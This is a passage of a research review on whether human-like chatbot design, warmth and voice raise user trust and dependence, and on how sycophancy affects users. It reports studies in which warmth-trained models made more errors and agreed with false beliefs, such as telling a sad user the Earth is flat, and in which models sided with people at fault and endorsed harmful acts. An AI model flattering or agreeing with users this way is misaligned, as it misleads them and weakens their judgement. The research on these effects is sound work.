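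Fang and colleagues, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, ran a larger trial. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

The researchers measured emotional dependence with questions about needing the chatbot and feeling distressed without it. After they adjusted for time spent chatting, the expressive voice was associated with the least dependence and text with the most, which suggests that a more human-like design does not always make people more attached. Dependence was low overall, averaging 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week.

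The adjustment for time spent chatting makes this result harder to interpret. People with the expressive voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, and those who chatted longer tended to be more dependent. If the voice caused people to chat longer, the adjustment would hide some of its effect. The comparison with text also doesn't isolate the effect of voice, because the text chatbot gave empathetic replies more often than the expressive voice (43%) or the neutral one (29%), and participants disclosed more about themselves when typing. Fang and colleagues suggest that people who only read the replies may imagine whatever voice or personality suits them.

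Participants who trusted ChatGPT more at the end of the trial were also more dependent on it, as were those who thought it shared their emotions. But participants who thought it could recognize their distress and express concern socialized slightly more with other people. These associations don't establish causation, and Fang and colleagues describe them as ideas for later experiments. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small drop in loneliness across all participants could have had another cause, such as the time of year.

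Both trials measured feelings and reported effects. Neither tested whether the more attached participants were worse at noticing a chatbot's errors, so neither can connect attachment with misjudged reliability.

### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Researchers often use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for overlapping things. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found inconsistent terms and very different measures. They also found that studies often measured something other than what they set out to study. For example, a questionnaire about how often people delegate work to ChatGPT would be a poor measure of emotional dependence, whatever its title.

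The underlying studies are mostly weak as well. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 51 papers on conversational AI, of which 22 reported original empirical results. Yan rated 16 of these as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Yan selected and assessed all the papers alone, so the ratings are one person's judgment. The search records are also incomplete.

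Better questionnaires may help researchers distinguish between kinds of attachment to AI. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people. The scale separately measures emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and feeling that AI deserves respect or moral consideration. A user can score high on closeness and still see friends as often as before, which a single combined score would not show.

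Some people feel close to chatbots and miss the earlier version when a chatbot changes. Research has not yet shown how many are attached in the strict sense, or that heavy use is usually an addiction.

### Why warmth is a poor guide to accuracy

Among people, a warm manner is some evidence of good intentions and reliability. Psychologists use "warmth" to mean an impression of whether someone intends to help or harm. A doctor who remembers a patient's worries has made some effort, and may well have made an effort with the diagnosis too. This inference is reasonable, though it often fails because kind people also tell white lies and soften bad news.

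A developer can give a chatbot a warm manner without making it any more careful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this with five language models and measured how their answers changed, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning and factual accuracy, then trained the models on the rewritten replies. People who compared the models' replies before and after this training rated the later ones as warmer.

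The researchers tested both versions of each model on medical questions, general trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across these tasks. After the warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The increases reported in the abstract are larger, at 10 to 30 points, and presumably come from particular models or conditions.

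Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher also added personal remarks to the questions. In one example, a user says they have been feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
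| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (average of sadness, anger and happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The increase was larger for sad users, who may be especially likely to turn to a warm chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano's results suggest that those who also want company will tend to see the chatbot as more human.

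Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. These versions did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models gave shorter answers, but that explained little of the difference. They had evidently kept their general abilities, since they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

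The cold versions make it fairly likely that warmth was responsible, although warm and cold writing may differ in other ways. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so the rewriting may have introduced some inaccuracies into the training material. Instructing a model to be warm without retraining it had smaller and less consistent effects.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Models learn from human writing, in which warmth and honesty often conflict, and so may learn to produce agreement along with kindness. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters may reward a kind answer over a correct one. In either case, a developer who tries to change only a model's style may also change the content of its answers.

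In the earlier worked example, both assistants were right 95% of the time, and users of the human-like assistant made fewer errors than users of the plain one (4 against 7.25 per 100 questions). If warmth training lowered the human-like assistant's accuracy to 88%, its users would make 9.6 errors per 100, more than users of the plain assistant, even though they were no more trusting than before.

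A warm version of a good model may still be more accurate than a plain version of a poor one, so users cannot tell from a product's manner whether it is more or less accurate than its competitors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher measured only the models' answers, not whether people believed them, so their experiment does not show that warmth makes users less likely to check those answers.

### Trust in flattering answers

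Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how common it is and how people respond to it. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. In every case the forum's verdict was that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

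They also tested statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47%. That figure counts only replies that took a clear position, which a typical model did for about 1,400 of the more than 6,500 statements.

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on users in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

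| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These differences are in points on scales from 1 to 7. Flattery also changed what people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who received flattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

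Participants also thought better of the AI that flattered them. In the first and third experiments, they rated it 6% to 8% higher for performance, which meant being dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous, and 6% to 9% higher for moral qualities such as honesty and goodwill. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. In the imagined disputes, where the forum's verdict provides a standard, people rated the answer that departed from that verdict as more dependable. If the forum is a fair judge, this is direct evidence that people can misjudge reliability.

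The live chats are harder to assess because nobody had established who was at fault in participants' own disputes, and the researchers had chosen ambiguous kinds of conflict. The critical model would have blamed even someone who had done nothing wrong. There was no neutral version for comparison, so some of the difference in trust may also have come from people giving lower ratings to a chatbot that criticized them unfairly.

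The experiment that varied the tone comes closest to testing human-like design. Its friendly replies made the same points as the machine-like ones, but in the casual style of a close friend. The tone did not significantly affect how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends, so the agreement must have caused the harm.

Tone did affect moral trust, by changing the effect of flattery. Flattery raised moral trust by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the tone was machine-like, but the published estimates imply that it added almost nothing when the tone was friendly. Warmth therefore did not make people more vulnerable to flattery in this experiment, possibly because a friendly critic seemed about as well-meaning as a friendly flatterer.

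In the other labelling experiment, all the replies came from AI, but participants trusted them more and rated them higher when they thought a person had written them. Flattery changed participants' judgments of the dispute about equally under both labels. People can therefore report less trust in a chatbot and still be just as swayed by it. This also bears on whether reminding people that a chatbot is not human would help.

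Seeing the AI as a machine may even have misled some participants. Flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the flattering AI as "fair" or "honest". Users who think of a chatbot as a neutral machine can overrate its advice as much as those who think of it as a friend.

Together with the warmth-training research, these results suggest that a warm manner can lead indirectly to misplaced trust. A friendly tone by itself had little effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. But training a model to be warm can also make it agree with users more, and people trust a model that agrees with them. Experiments support each step, although neither research team tested the whole sequence on the same users and models.

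### Whether newer models do better

The five models in the warmth experiment all date from 2024, so the results do not show how much accuracy a current model would lose. The loss may be smaller. In the published charts, GPT-4o lost fewer percentage points than the weaker Qwen-32b, and a model that makes fewer errors may be harder to sway from correct answers. But the largest proportional increases in errors came on tasks where the original models made the fewest. Greater knowledge would also help less with personal advice, where there is often no correct answer.

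Cheng, Lee and colleagues included GPT-5 among the models they tested between March and August 2025, but an average over 11 models from different companies cannot show a trend. Developers sometimes act on the problem, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality over concerns about sycophancy. But they also have a reason to keep some of the flattery, because people prefer the flattering version and say they would use it again. Researchers would need to repeat the warm and cold training on current models, and include sad users and wrong beliefs in the tests, to find out whether the gap has narrowed.

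## Whether human-like design raises trust

A friendly tone did little by itself in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments, but makers can also make a product seem more human by giving it a name, a voice or the word "I". Experiments have had mixed results on whether such features raise trust. People stayed calmer in a simulated crash when their self-driving car had a name and a voice, and people rated a system's answers as more accurate when they heard them spoken. But people in six countries did not entrust a chatbot with more money when researchers made it seem more human. These results fit together best if people trust a system mainly because it seems competent, so human-like features raise trust only when they make the system seem more capable.

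### A self-driving car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley randomly assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to one of three cars. The first was an ordinary car that participants drove themselves. The second could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third drove in the same way, but the researchers called it Iris, referred to it as female and had it deliver much the same script in a recorded human voice. Participants rated the car after a six-minute drive. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash designed to be practically unavoidable. The researchers recorded participants' heart rates and filmed their reactions.

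People who rode with Iris scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on overall trust than people in the plain self-driving car. By convention, a difference measured this way (Cohen's *d*) is small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8.

The overall score combined two measures that gave different results. The two self-driving cars did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about such things as how safe people felt and how willing they were to give up control. Iris's passengers were clearly calmer (*d* = 0.68) on the other measure, which combined the rise in heart rate after the crash with how startled people looked to student raters. According to the paper's discussion, Iris's passengers also reported more trust, but the questionnaire results neither establish this nor rule it out. The published statistics imply a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations in Iris's favour, which an experiment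 with about 33 people in each group would usually fail to detect.

A calm reaction to a crash is also an odd measure of trust, because a voice may soothe people without convincing them that the car drives well. People in the plain self-driving car reported far more trust in their vehicle than people who drove themselves, yet they reacted to the crash no more calmly. If calmness measured trust, they should have been calmer.

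Waytz and colleagues expected human-like features to work by making the car seem more capable. They were interested in confidence that a machine will do what its makers built it to do, whether or not that is good for anyone. On their account, a military robot would seem more lethal if it seemed able to think. Their questions about the car's human qualities were therefore practical, asking participants to rate its intelligence, its sense of its surroundings, its foresight and its ability to plan a route. Iris received higher ratings (*d* = 0.65), and these ratings statistically accounted for the link between the type of car and trust.

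However, a car that anticipates what is about to happen drives better, so the questions come close to measuring perceived competence. Naturally, people trusted a car they thought could drive. The analysis also included the ordinary car, which could not drive itself, and this probably made the link look stronger than it would have if only the two self-driving cars had been compared.

### Pooled results for robots

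Meta-analyses generally find that human-like design raises trust. Roesler and colleagues (2021) covered 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants and found a medium-sized benefit for trust, according to *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024). *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined 108 samples with 11,053 people who had dealt with service robots, a category that included chatbots. It also found a positive link with trust, according to Haresamudram and colleagues.

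However, Blut and colleagues measured customers' perceptions of how human a robot was, not how human its makers had tried to make it. Adding a face might therefore not have the same effect. People who already trust a robot may also be more willing to describe it in human terms.

The results behind the average are also mixed. Some of the studies that Blut and colleagues discuss found that people were more willing to use a human-like robot, some found no difference, and some found that people preferred a machine-like one. One explanation for the last finding is the "uncanny valley", the idea that a robot that looks almost human can seem creepy. In the pooled data, human-likeness affected people's willingness to use a robot more through how intelligent and useful it seemed than through rapport. That fits the practical reading of the Iris experiment.

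### A voice and the word "I"

For chatbots, the clearest evidence of an effect comes from an experiment that kept the answers the same across conditions. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) tested 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90. Participants clicked to send 20 ready-made questions about cooking, travel, careers, health disorders and medications, such as whether to take Topamax while already taking Tylenol. They then saw prepared replies from what looked like a language model. Some only read the replies, while others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The replies began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". A later analysis of part of the same data, *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026), describes the procedure in more detail.

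Participants who heard the voice rated the system as more human and its answers as more accurate. The word "I" made answers seem more accurate and less risky in only one context, which could easily happen by chance when researchers test several.

Since both groups received the same answers, the voice must have changed how people judged them, but not necessarily by making the system seem human. Hearing and reading an answer together may make it easier to follow, and people may mistake an easy answer for an accurate one. The human-likeness questions can't show which explanation is right, because one of the five pairs of opposites was "incompetent" and "competent", so the scores partly reflect how competent people thought the system was. With so many participants, even a small difference would have been statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that the voice had a large effect.

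### A more human-like chatbot in six countries

In their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues changed much more than a voice or a pronoun. The study had 400 participants in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. All of them chatted with GPT-4o and knew it was an AI.

The researchers created four chatbots by combining two designs, human-like and machine-like, with two levels of sociability. The human-like design had a picture of a person, a local first name (Alex in English) and an informal style with emojis, and its replies varied in length and speed. The machine-like design had a picture of a robot and replied promptly in a neutral tone. The more sociable chatbots were warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the others kept to facts and the task.

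The changes made the chatbot seem modestly more human. On a five-point scale, ratings of human-likeness rose by 0.20 points with the design features alone, 0.18 with sociability alone and 0.39 (about a third of a standard deviation) with both.

Human-like design did not raise trust. In the trust game, participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like chatbot as to the least human-like one (*d* = 0.002), and questionnaires showed no overall increase either. Participants did send the most human-like chatbot more messages (*d* = 0.25). They may have been answering its follow-up questions, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that the chatbot also wrote more, so each side may have encouraged the other. A company could therefore get longer conversations from a human-like design without any increase in trust.

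The researchers also tested whether the difference in the trust game was small enough to ignore, and concluded that it was less than 0.2 standard deviations. This rules out an effect as large as the one reported for Iris, but a slight effect is still possible. With about 600 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be between about −0.11 and +0.12 standard deviations.

A slight effect was also the most anyone should have expected, because this chatbot's human-likeness rose by only about 0.32 standard deviations. If, for illustration, a one-standard-deviation rise in human-likeness raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations, trust should have risen by 0.32 × 0.3, or roughly 0.1 standard deviations. The experiment could have missed an effect that small. A product that seemed far more human might still earn noticeably more trust.

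Smaller studies have also failed to find a general effect. Haresamudram and colleagues showed people videos of a conversational agent with the body of either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, and one of four voices that differed in how human they sounded. Body and voice each changed how human the agent seemed, but neither significantly changed trust.

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, five of which dealt with human-like qualities. Four of the five were experiments, and their results were mixed. In one, giving an agent a voice that did not match its appearance did not affect whether people acted as though they trusted it. In another, human-like explanations produced no more trust than other kinds. In the fifth study, long-term users of a personal assistant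 who saw theirs as more human also credited it with more integrity. As with the pooled robot data, either perception could have led to the other.

### Bodies, voices and text

Human-like design may raise trust when people can see or hear it but not when it is only in text. Iris spoke and drove a car, and the meta-analyses draw heavily on studies of robots, whereas the chatbot in the six-country study communicated only by typing.

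Giving AI a body does not seem to raise trust. When Haresamudram and colleagues replaced a speaker with a humanoid robot, trust did not change significantly. Two healthcare studies in the review by Abramson and colleagues found that people trusted text more than speech or an embodied agent, because text was easier to process. The studies are weak evidence, since they averaged only 18 participants and shared four authors.

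Voice is a better candidate. Waytz and colleagues and Cohn and colleagues both compared a system with a voice to one without, while Haresamudram and colleagues compared different voices. Having a voice at all might raise trust even if a more human-sounding voice adds nothing. But Waytz and colleagues gave Iris a name and a gender as well as a voice, so their experiment cannot show which of the three mattered. Researchers could test the idea by adding only a voice to the chatbot in the six-country study.

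### What people say, what they do and what they stand to lose

Of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, 24 measured trust only by asking people about it. If human-like design mainly affected what people say, these studies would make its effect on trust look larger than it is.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control it. Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 other mental capacities.

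Most people attributed little consciousness to ChatGPT. The median rating was 6, and 43% chose the lowest possible score. Those who gave higher ratings said they trusted ChatGPT more in general (correlation 0.25), but they were no more likely to take its advice, and if anything slightly less likely (−0.10). A researcher who had asked only about trust might have concluded that people rely more on a chatbot they believe to be conscious. Colombatto and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which human-like agents affected reported trust more than behaviour, and behaviour depended more on the accuracy of the advice.

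Questionnaires are still useful if they ask about trust in an AI's advice on a particular task, which seems to predict what people will do better than general trust does. How often people took ChatGPT's advice on the population task correlated at 0.58 with their trust in its advice on that task, compared with 0.41 for their trust in its advice generally.

The gap between words and actions does not explain why the design experiments disagree, however.

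| What the researchers changed | Seemed more human? | Reported trust | Behaviour or bodily reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a self-driving car a name, gender and voice | Yes | No clear difference | Calmer in a crash |
| Had a voice read out a system's answers | Yes | Answers rated more accurate | Not measured |
| Gave an agent a robot's body or a more human voice | Yes | No clear difference | Not measured |
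| Gave a chatbot a name, informal style and warmth | Yes | No overall rise | No more money sent; more messages |

The Iris experiment does not support the idea that human-like design affects words more than actions. That idea predicts that reported trust would rise and physical reactions would stay the same, but the opposite happened. In the six-country study, neither reported trust nor the money people sent increased overall. The studies also measured very different kinds of behaviour. Someone might stay calm in a crash, refuse to send money to an AI that maximizes its own points, and still accept its answer about the population of Colombia.

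Stakes might matter more, but these experiments hardly tested them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues deliberately kept to everyday conversation and warn that their result may not apply to someone seeking medical or financial advice. Cohn and colleagues included medications, but participants were not going to take the drugs. The crash with Iris raised people's heart rates, but everyone knew it was a simulation. To test stakes properly, researchers would have to vary both how much people could lose from a wrong answer and how human the system seemed.

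### Perceived competence

The most promising explanation is that human-like features affect trust through what they imply about ability. Colombatto and colleagues directly support this explanation because they examined two kinds of mental capacity separately. "Intelligence" included knowing, remembering, planning and reasoning, which is close to what other researchers call agency, while "experience" consisted of feelings such as happiness, fear and guilt. Participants gave ChatGPT average ratings of 59 out of 100 for intelligence and only 12 for experience.

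People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often. Among those who attributed almost no feelings to it, advice-taking was about 3 percentage points higher for each additional 10 points they gave it for intelligence. People who attributed more feelings to ChatGPT took its advice somewhat less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an emotional AI may seem volatile or biased, and so a poor source of facts. People who called ChatGPT conscious tended to credit it with both feelings and intelligence, and the researchers think the two opposing tendencies may cancel out.

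Nobody assigned these participants to see ChatGPT as intelligent, so something else could explain the pattern. For instance, people who had already received good answers from ChatGPT would have had reason both to rate it as intelligent and to follow its advice. The task also favoured intelligence, whereas someone seeking advice about a break-up may care more about whether the adviser seems to have feelings.

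Kadambi and colleagues assigned people to different chatbots, and their results show which changes raise trust. Fifty-eight participants talked to versions that differed in warmth and competence, and another 57 talked to versions that differed in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone feels, and affective empathy means appearing to share the feeling. The table gives the difference between the lowest and highest level of each trait, in points on seven-point scales.

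| Trait of the chatbot | Change in human-likeness | Change in perceived competence | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Competence | No clear change | +3.0 | +2.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Affective empathy | +0.5 | No clear change | No clear change |

Trust rose with the three traits that also raised perceived competence. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem slightly more human than cognitive empathy did but did not increase trust, so seeming human was evidently not enough to make users trust it more.

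In the competence conditions, trust rose by 2.3 points and perceived competence by 3.0, or about 0.78 points of trust for each point of competence. At that rate, the increase in perceived competence would roughly account for all the extra trust from cognitive empathy, but only about half of the extra trust from warmth. So warmth may also affect trust in some other way, perhaps by suggesting good intentions. The participants were mostly students. They also gave all these ratings together, so a general liking for one version could have raised several scores at once.

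Most of the gains came between the lowest and middle levels of a trait. Going from moderately to extremely warm made no clear difference to trust. This could help explain why trust did not rise in the six-country study, because GPT-4o has strong social skills by default and even its plainest version may already have been pleasant enough. The human-like features also left ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence unchanged, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest this is why trust did not rise.

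In one experiment that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, presenting an adviser as more human affected whether people took its advice only after the researchers adjusted for how competent it seemed. This could happen if people liked the human-like adviser but expected it to make more mistakes, so that the two effects offset each other. In another experiment, warmth increased trust more than competence did when a chatbot was human-like, but competence increased it more when the chatbot was machine-like. People therefore probably consider more than competence, but of the explanations tested here, competence has the most support.

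### Differences between countries

According to the abstract of the six-country study, design choices that foster trust in one country may reduce it in another. In Brazil, people who used a more human-like chatbot reported trusting it more, and were keener to use it again and more inclined to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with an informal style, a name and emojis but no added warmth had the opposite effects.

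These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the overall result. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but not a smaller one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also made 108 comparisons, covering six outcomes for three human-like versions in six countries. If human-like design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would still reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. The Brazilian results are more convincing than a single finding because several outcomes changed in the same direction, but those outcomes are related, so they don't independently confirm each other. The researchers call the country comparisons exploratory and warn against drawing definite conclusions about any one country.

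It is also unclear whether anthropomorphism contributed to the Japanese result. Even the chatbot with both sets of human-like features did not seem significantly more human to Japanese participants. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people who are used to human-like machines may be quicker to notice when one is inauthentic. A simpler possible explanation is that participants found slang and emojis from a stranger rude or unprofessional. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing a polite chatbot with a human name and face.

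Culture cannot explain the whole disagreement. Cohn and colleagues found their effect among Americans. In the six-country study, the human-like features made the chatbot seem more human to Americans, among others, but the paper does not single out Americans as a group whose trust rose.

### Age and growing familiarity

If Heyselaar is right that social responses fade as a technology becomes ordinary, people who grew up with talking machines should show the weakest social responses to them. The 2026 analysis by Cohn and colleagues compared 1,485 of the participants in the voice experiment across four generations. The youngest, Generation Z (aged 18 to 26), rated the system as less human, trusted it less and thought its answers less accurate.

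But hearing a voice raised ratings of human-likeness and accuracy by similar amounts in every age group. If familiarity had weakened the response to human-like features, the voice should have raised the youngest group's ratings less. The youngest seem instead to have started with less trust. This is a new analysis of the earlier experiment, so it is not independent evidence that voices raise trust.

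The low trust among the young may not be general either. Cohn and colleagues list earlier studies in which younger people were less trusting of self-driving cars, virtual assistants and a customer service chatbot, but more trusting of voice assistants such as Alexa and of chatbots that stored their personal data. A survey taken at one time also cannot separate the effects of age and generation, so it cannot show whether today's 20-year-olds will become more trusting by the time they are 50. The published estimates from the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues imply that ratings of human-likeness were highest among participants in roughly their late forties.

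Generations also differed in what they would check. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an earlier summary of the project, reports that baby boomers were more likely to say they would verify answers about medications and health disorders, while Generation Z was more likely to say so about cooking. Young people's low overall trust in the system did not make them the most careful about every subject. Older people probably take more medicines, so they have good reason to check answers about them.

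Colombatto and colleagues found that familiarity with chatbots, measured by how often people used them, was unrelated to how conscious they thought ChatGPT was or how often they took its advice. However, people who often used companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious but took less of its advice, while people who often used voice assistants took more of it. The share who said that ChatGPT had no consciousness at all was 43%, up from 33% in a survey 13 months earlier, but Colombatto and colleagues attributed the decline in consciousness ratings to differences between the samples.

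### Whether the extra trust is misplaced

None of these results alone shows that users trusted the systems too much or too little, because the researchers did not compare users' trust in more and less human-like systems with how reliable those systems were.

The population task comes closest, because each question had a right answer. Participants were right 62.7% of the time before seeing the advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. Each question offered only two countries, so when a participant and the adviser disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Since they were about equally accurate, the adviser was right in about half of these cases. Participants switched in 58% of them and finished with 63.1% right. Always switching would have worked about as well as never switching, so the task cannot show whether people who saw ChatGPT as intelligent relied on it too much. Switching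 was also reasonable given what the researchers had told participants, since the real ChatGPT would probably have known far more about populations than the people whose answers they saw.

Participants took the advice about as often in the second half of the task as in the first, and those who happened to get more accurate advice did not follow it significantly more. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they had little opportunity to learn, and this may not have been blind trust.

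In the driving simulator, the human-like design may have improved one judgment. The other driver was clearly at fault for the crash, yet people in the plain self-driving car blamed their own vehicle and its makers more than Iris's passengers did (*d* = 0.44). The same leniency would have been a mistake if Iris had caused the crash, but Waytz and colleagues did not test that case. Participants in both self-driving cars looked away from the road less than 3% of the time, so there is no sign that Iris's passengers had stopped paying attention.

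The voice experiment offers the strongest hint of a distortion. People rated the accuracy of identical answers differently depending on whether they heard or read them, so the two groups' average ratings cannot both have been right. But the voice would have made the ratings more accurate if readers had underrated good answers, and less accurate if readers had already overrated poor ones. To find out which happened, researchers would have to compare the ratings with the answers' actual accuracy.

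## Accepting wrong answers and deciding whether to check

Extra trust does harm when it leads a user to accept a wrong answer. A user's overall rate of agreement with the assistant doesn't measure how often this happens. Suppose an assistant is right half the time on questions with two options, and two people each accept 75% of its answers. One accepts all the right answers and half the wrong ones, and so gets 75% of the questions right. The other accepts 75% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, and so gets only 50% of the questions right, the same as expected from guessing.

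The effects of anthropomorphism seem modest in experiments that separate right answers from wrong ones. Presenting AI as a companion hardly changes which answers people accept. A warm manner seems to make people accept more wrong answers, but there is no clear sign that it makes them check less.

### Companions, tools and machines

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a short video about AI companions raised viewers' ratings of language models' mental capacities. Participants also answered a question about trust, and a follow-up experiment examined reliance.

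The three videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how models learn from data. They differed only in one section, where the machine video explained how a model produces text, the tool video described tasks that suit a model, and the companion video presented a model as a possible social partner with intentions.

People who saw the companion video rated cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering higher than everyone else did, averaging 5.00 out of 7 compared with 4.47. They also gave higher ratings (2.15 compared with 1.62) to capacities that Chen and colleagues call emotional, although these include having intentions and free will. These averages differ from those in the earlier version of the paper, which grouped the capacities differently.

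But people who saw the tool video trusted the models' outputs the most, averaging 4.77 out of 7. Those who saw the companion video trusted them the least of the four groups, averaging 4.31. The tool video may have increased trust by telling people what the models are good at. Its viewers were also more confident than people who saw no video that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

The second experiment, in August 2025, had 604 participants, none of whom used language models more than twice a week. They watched one of the same videos or none, and answered eight factual questions with two options each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with an answer of about 100 words, which the researchers had prepared in advance and attributed to a fictitious assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right. Half of the right answers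 and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. For example, Theta told participants that they could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

| | Share of Theta's answers that participants accepted |
|---|---|
| After no video | 76% |
| After the machine video | 75% |
| After the tool video | 74% |
| After the companion video | 77% |
| When Theta was right | 71% |
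| When Theta was wrong | 80% |
| When the answer was consistent | 85% |
| When the answer contradicted itself | 62% |

The videos did not significantly change how often people agreed with Theta overall. Participants were poorly calibrated. They accepted about 80% of Theta's wrong answers, rejected about 29% of its right ones, and got only about 45% of the questions right.

Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may have started with mistaken beliefs about these subjects. Someone who already thought that food takes 30 seconds would agree with Theta's wrong answer without relying on it. But mistaken beliefs cannot explain all of the agreement, because the researchers chose at random which answer Theta gave. Participants chose the right option 71% of the time when Theta gave it and about 20% of the time when Theta gave the wrong one, so Theta's answers must have caused that gap of about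 50 percentage points.

### Why beliefs and reliance came apart

The companion video could change beliefs without changing reliance partly because the two are only weakly related. Participants who attributed more cognitive capacity to language models agreed with Theta more often, but attributing emotions to them made no clear difference. Colombatto and colleagues found a similar contrast between attributing intelligence and attributing feelings.

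The published estimate implies that rating the models' cognitive capacities one point higher corresponds to an increase in the chance of agreeing from, for example, 75% to about 78%. In the first experiment, the companion video raised those ratings by about half a point. Even if the ratings do influence reliance, that increase would add less than two percentage points of agreement, which this experiment was too small to detect.

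The companion video raised ratings of emotional capacities about as much as ratings of cognitive ones, but emotional capacities have little to do with questions about digestion or diving. They might matter more to someone who wants comfort or relationship advice.

Using the assistant also weakened the video's effect. Companion-video viewers who rated the models' cognitive capacities before using Theta's answers gave them 5.83, while those who rated them afterwards gave 5.41. Ratings showed a similar drop among viewers of the tool video. By then, participants had read several answers that contradicted themselves, which was more direct evidence of what a model could do than any video had provided.

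Participants spent an average of 77 seconds on questions where Theta's answer contradicted itself, compared with 57 seconds on the rest, and were about twice as likely to write a follow-up question (43% against 22%). But when Theta was wrong, they spent less time on the question than when it was right, and felt more confident in their own answer. People who look for contradictions will therefore miss errors in answers that are consistent.

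The machine video seems to have made people more alert to contradictions. Its viewers accepted 57% of the self-contradictory answers, while the published averages imply about 64% for everyone else. Rejecting those answers was no advantage here, because they were right as often as the consistent ones, about 45% of the time across all participants. In ordinary use, a contradiction probably signals an error more often than not, so any extra suspicion from describing AI in mechanical terms should help more.

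### A warm chatbot and the decision to check

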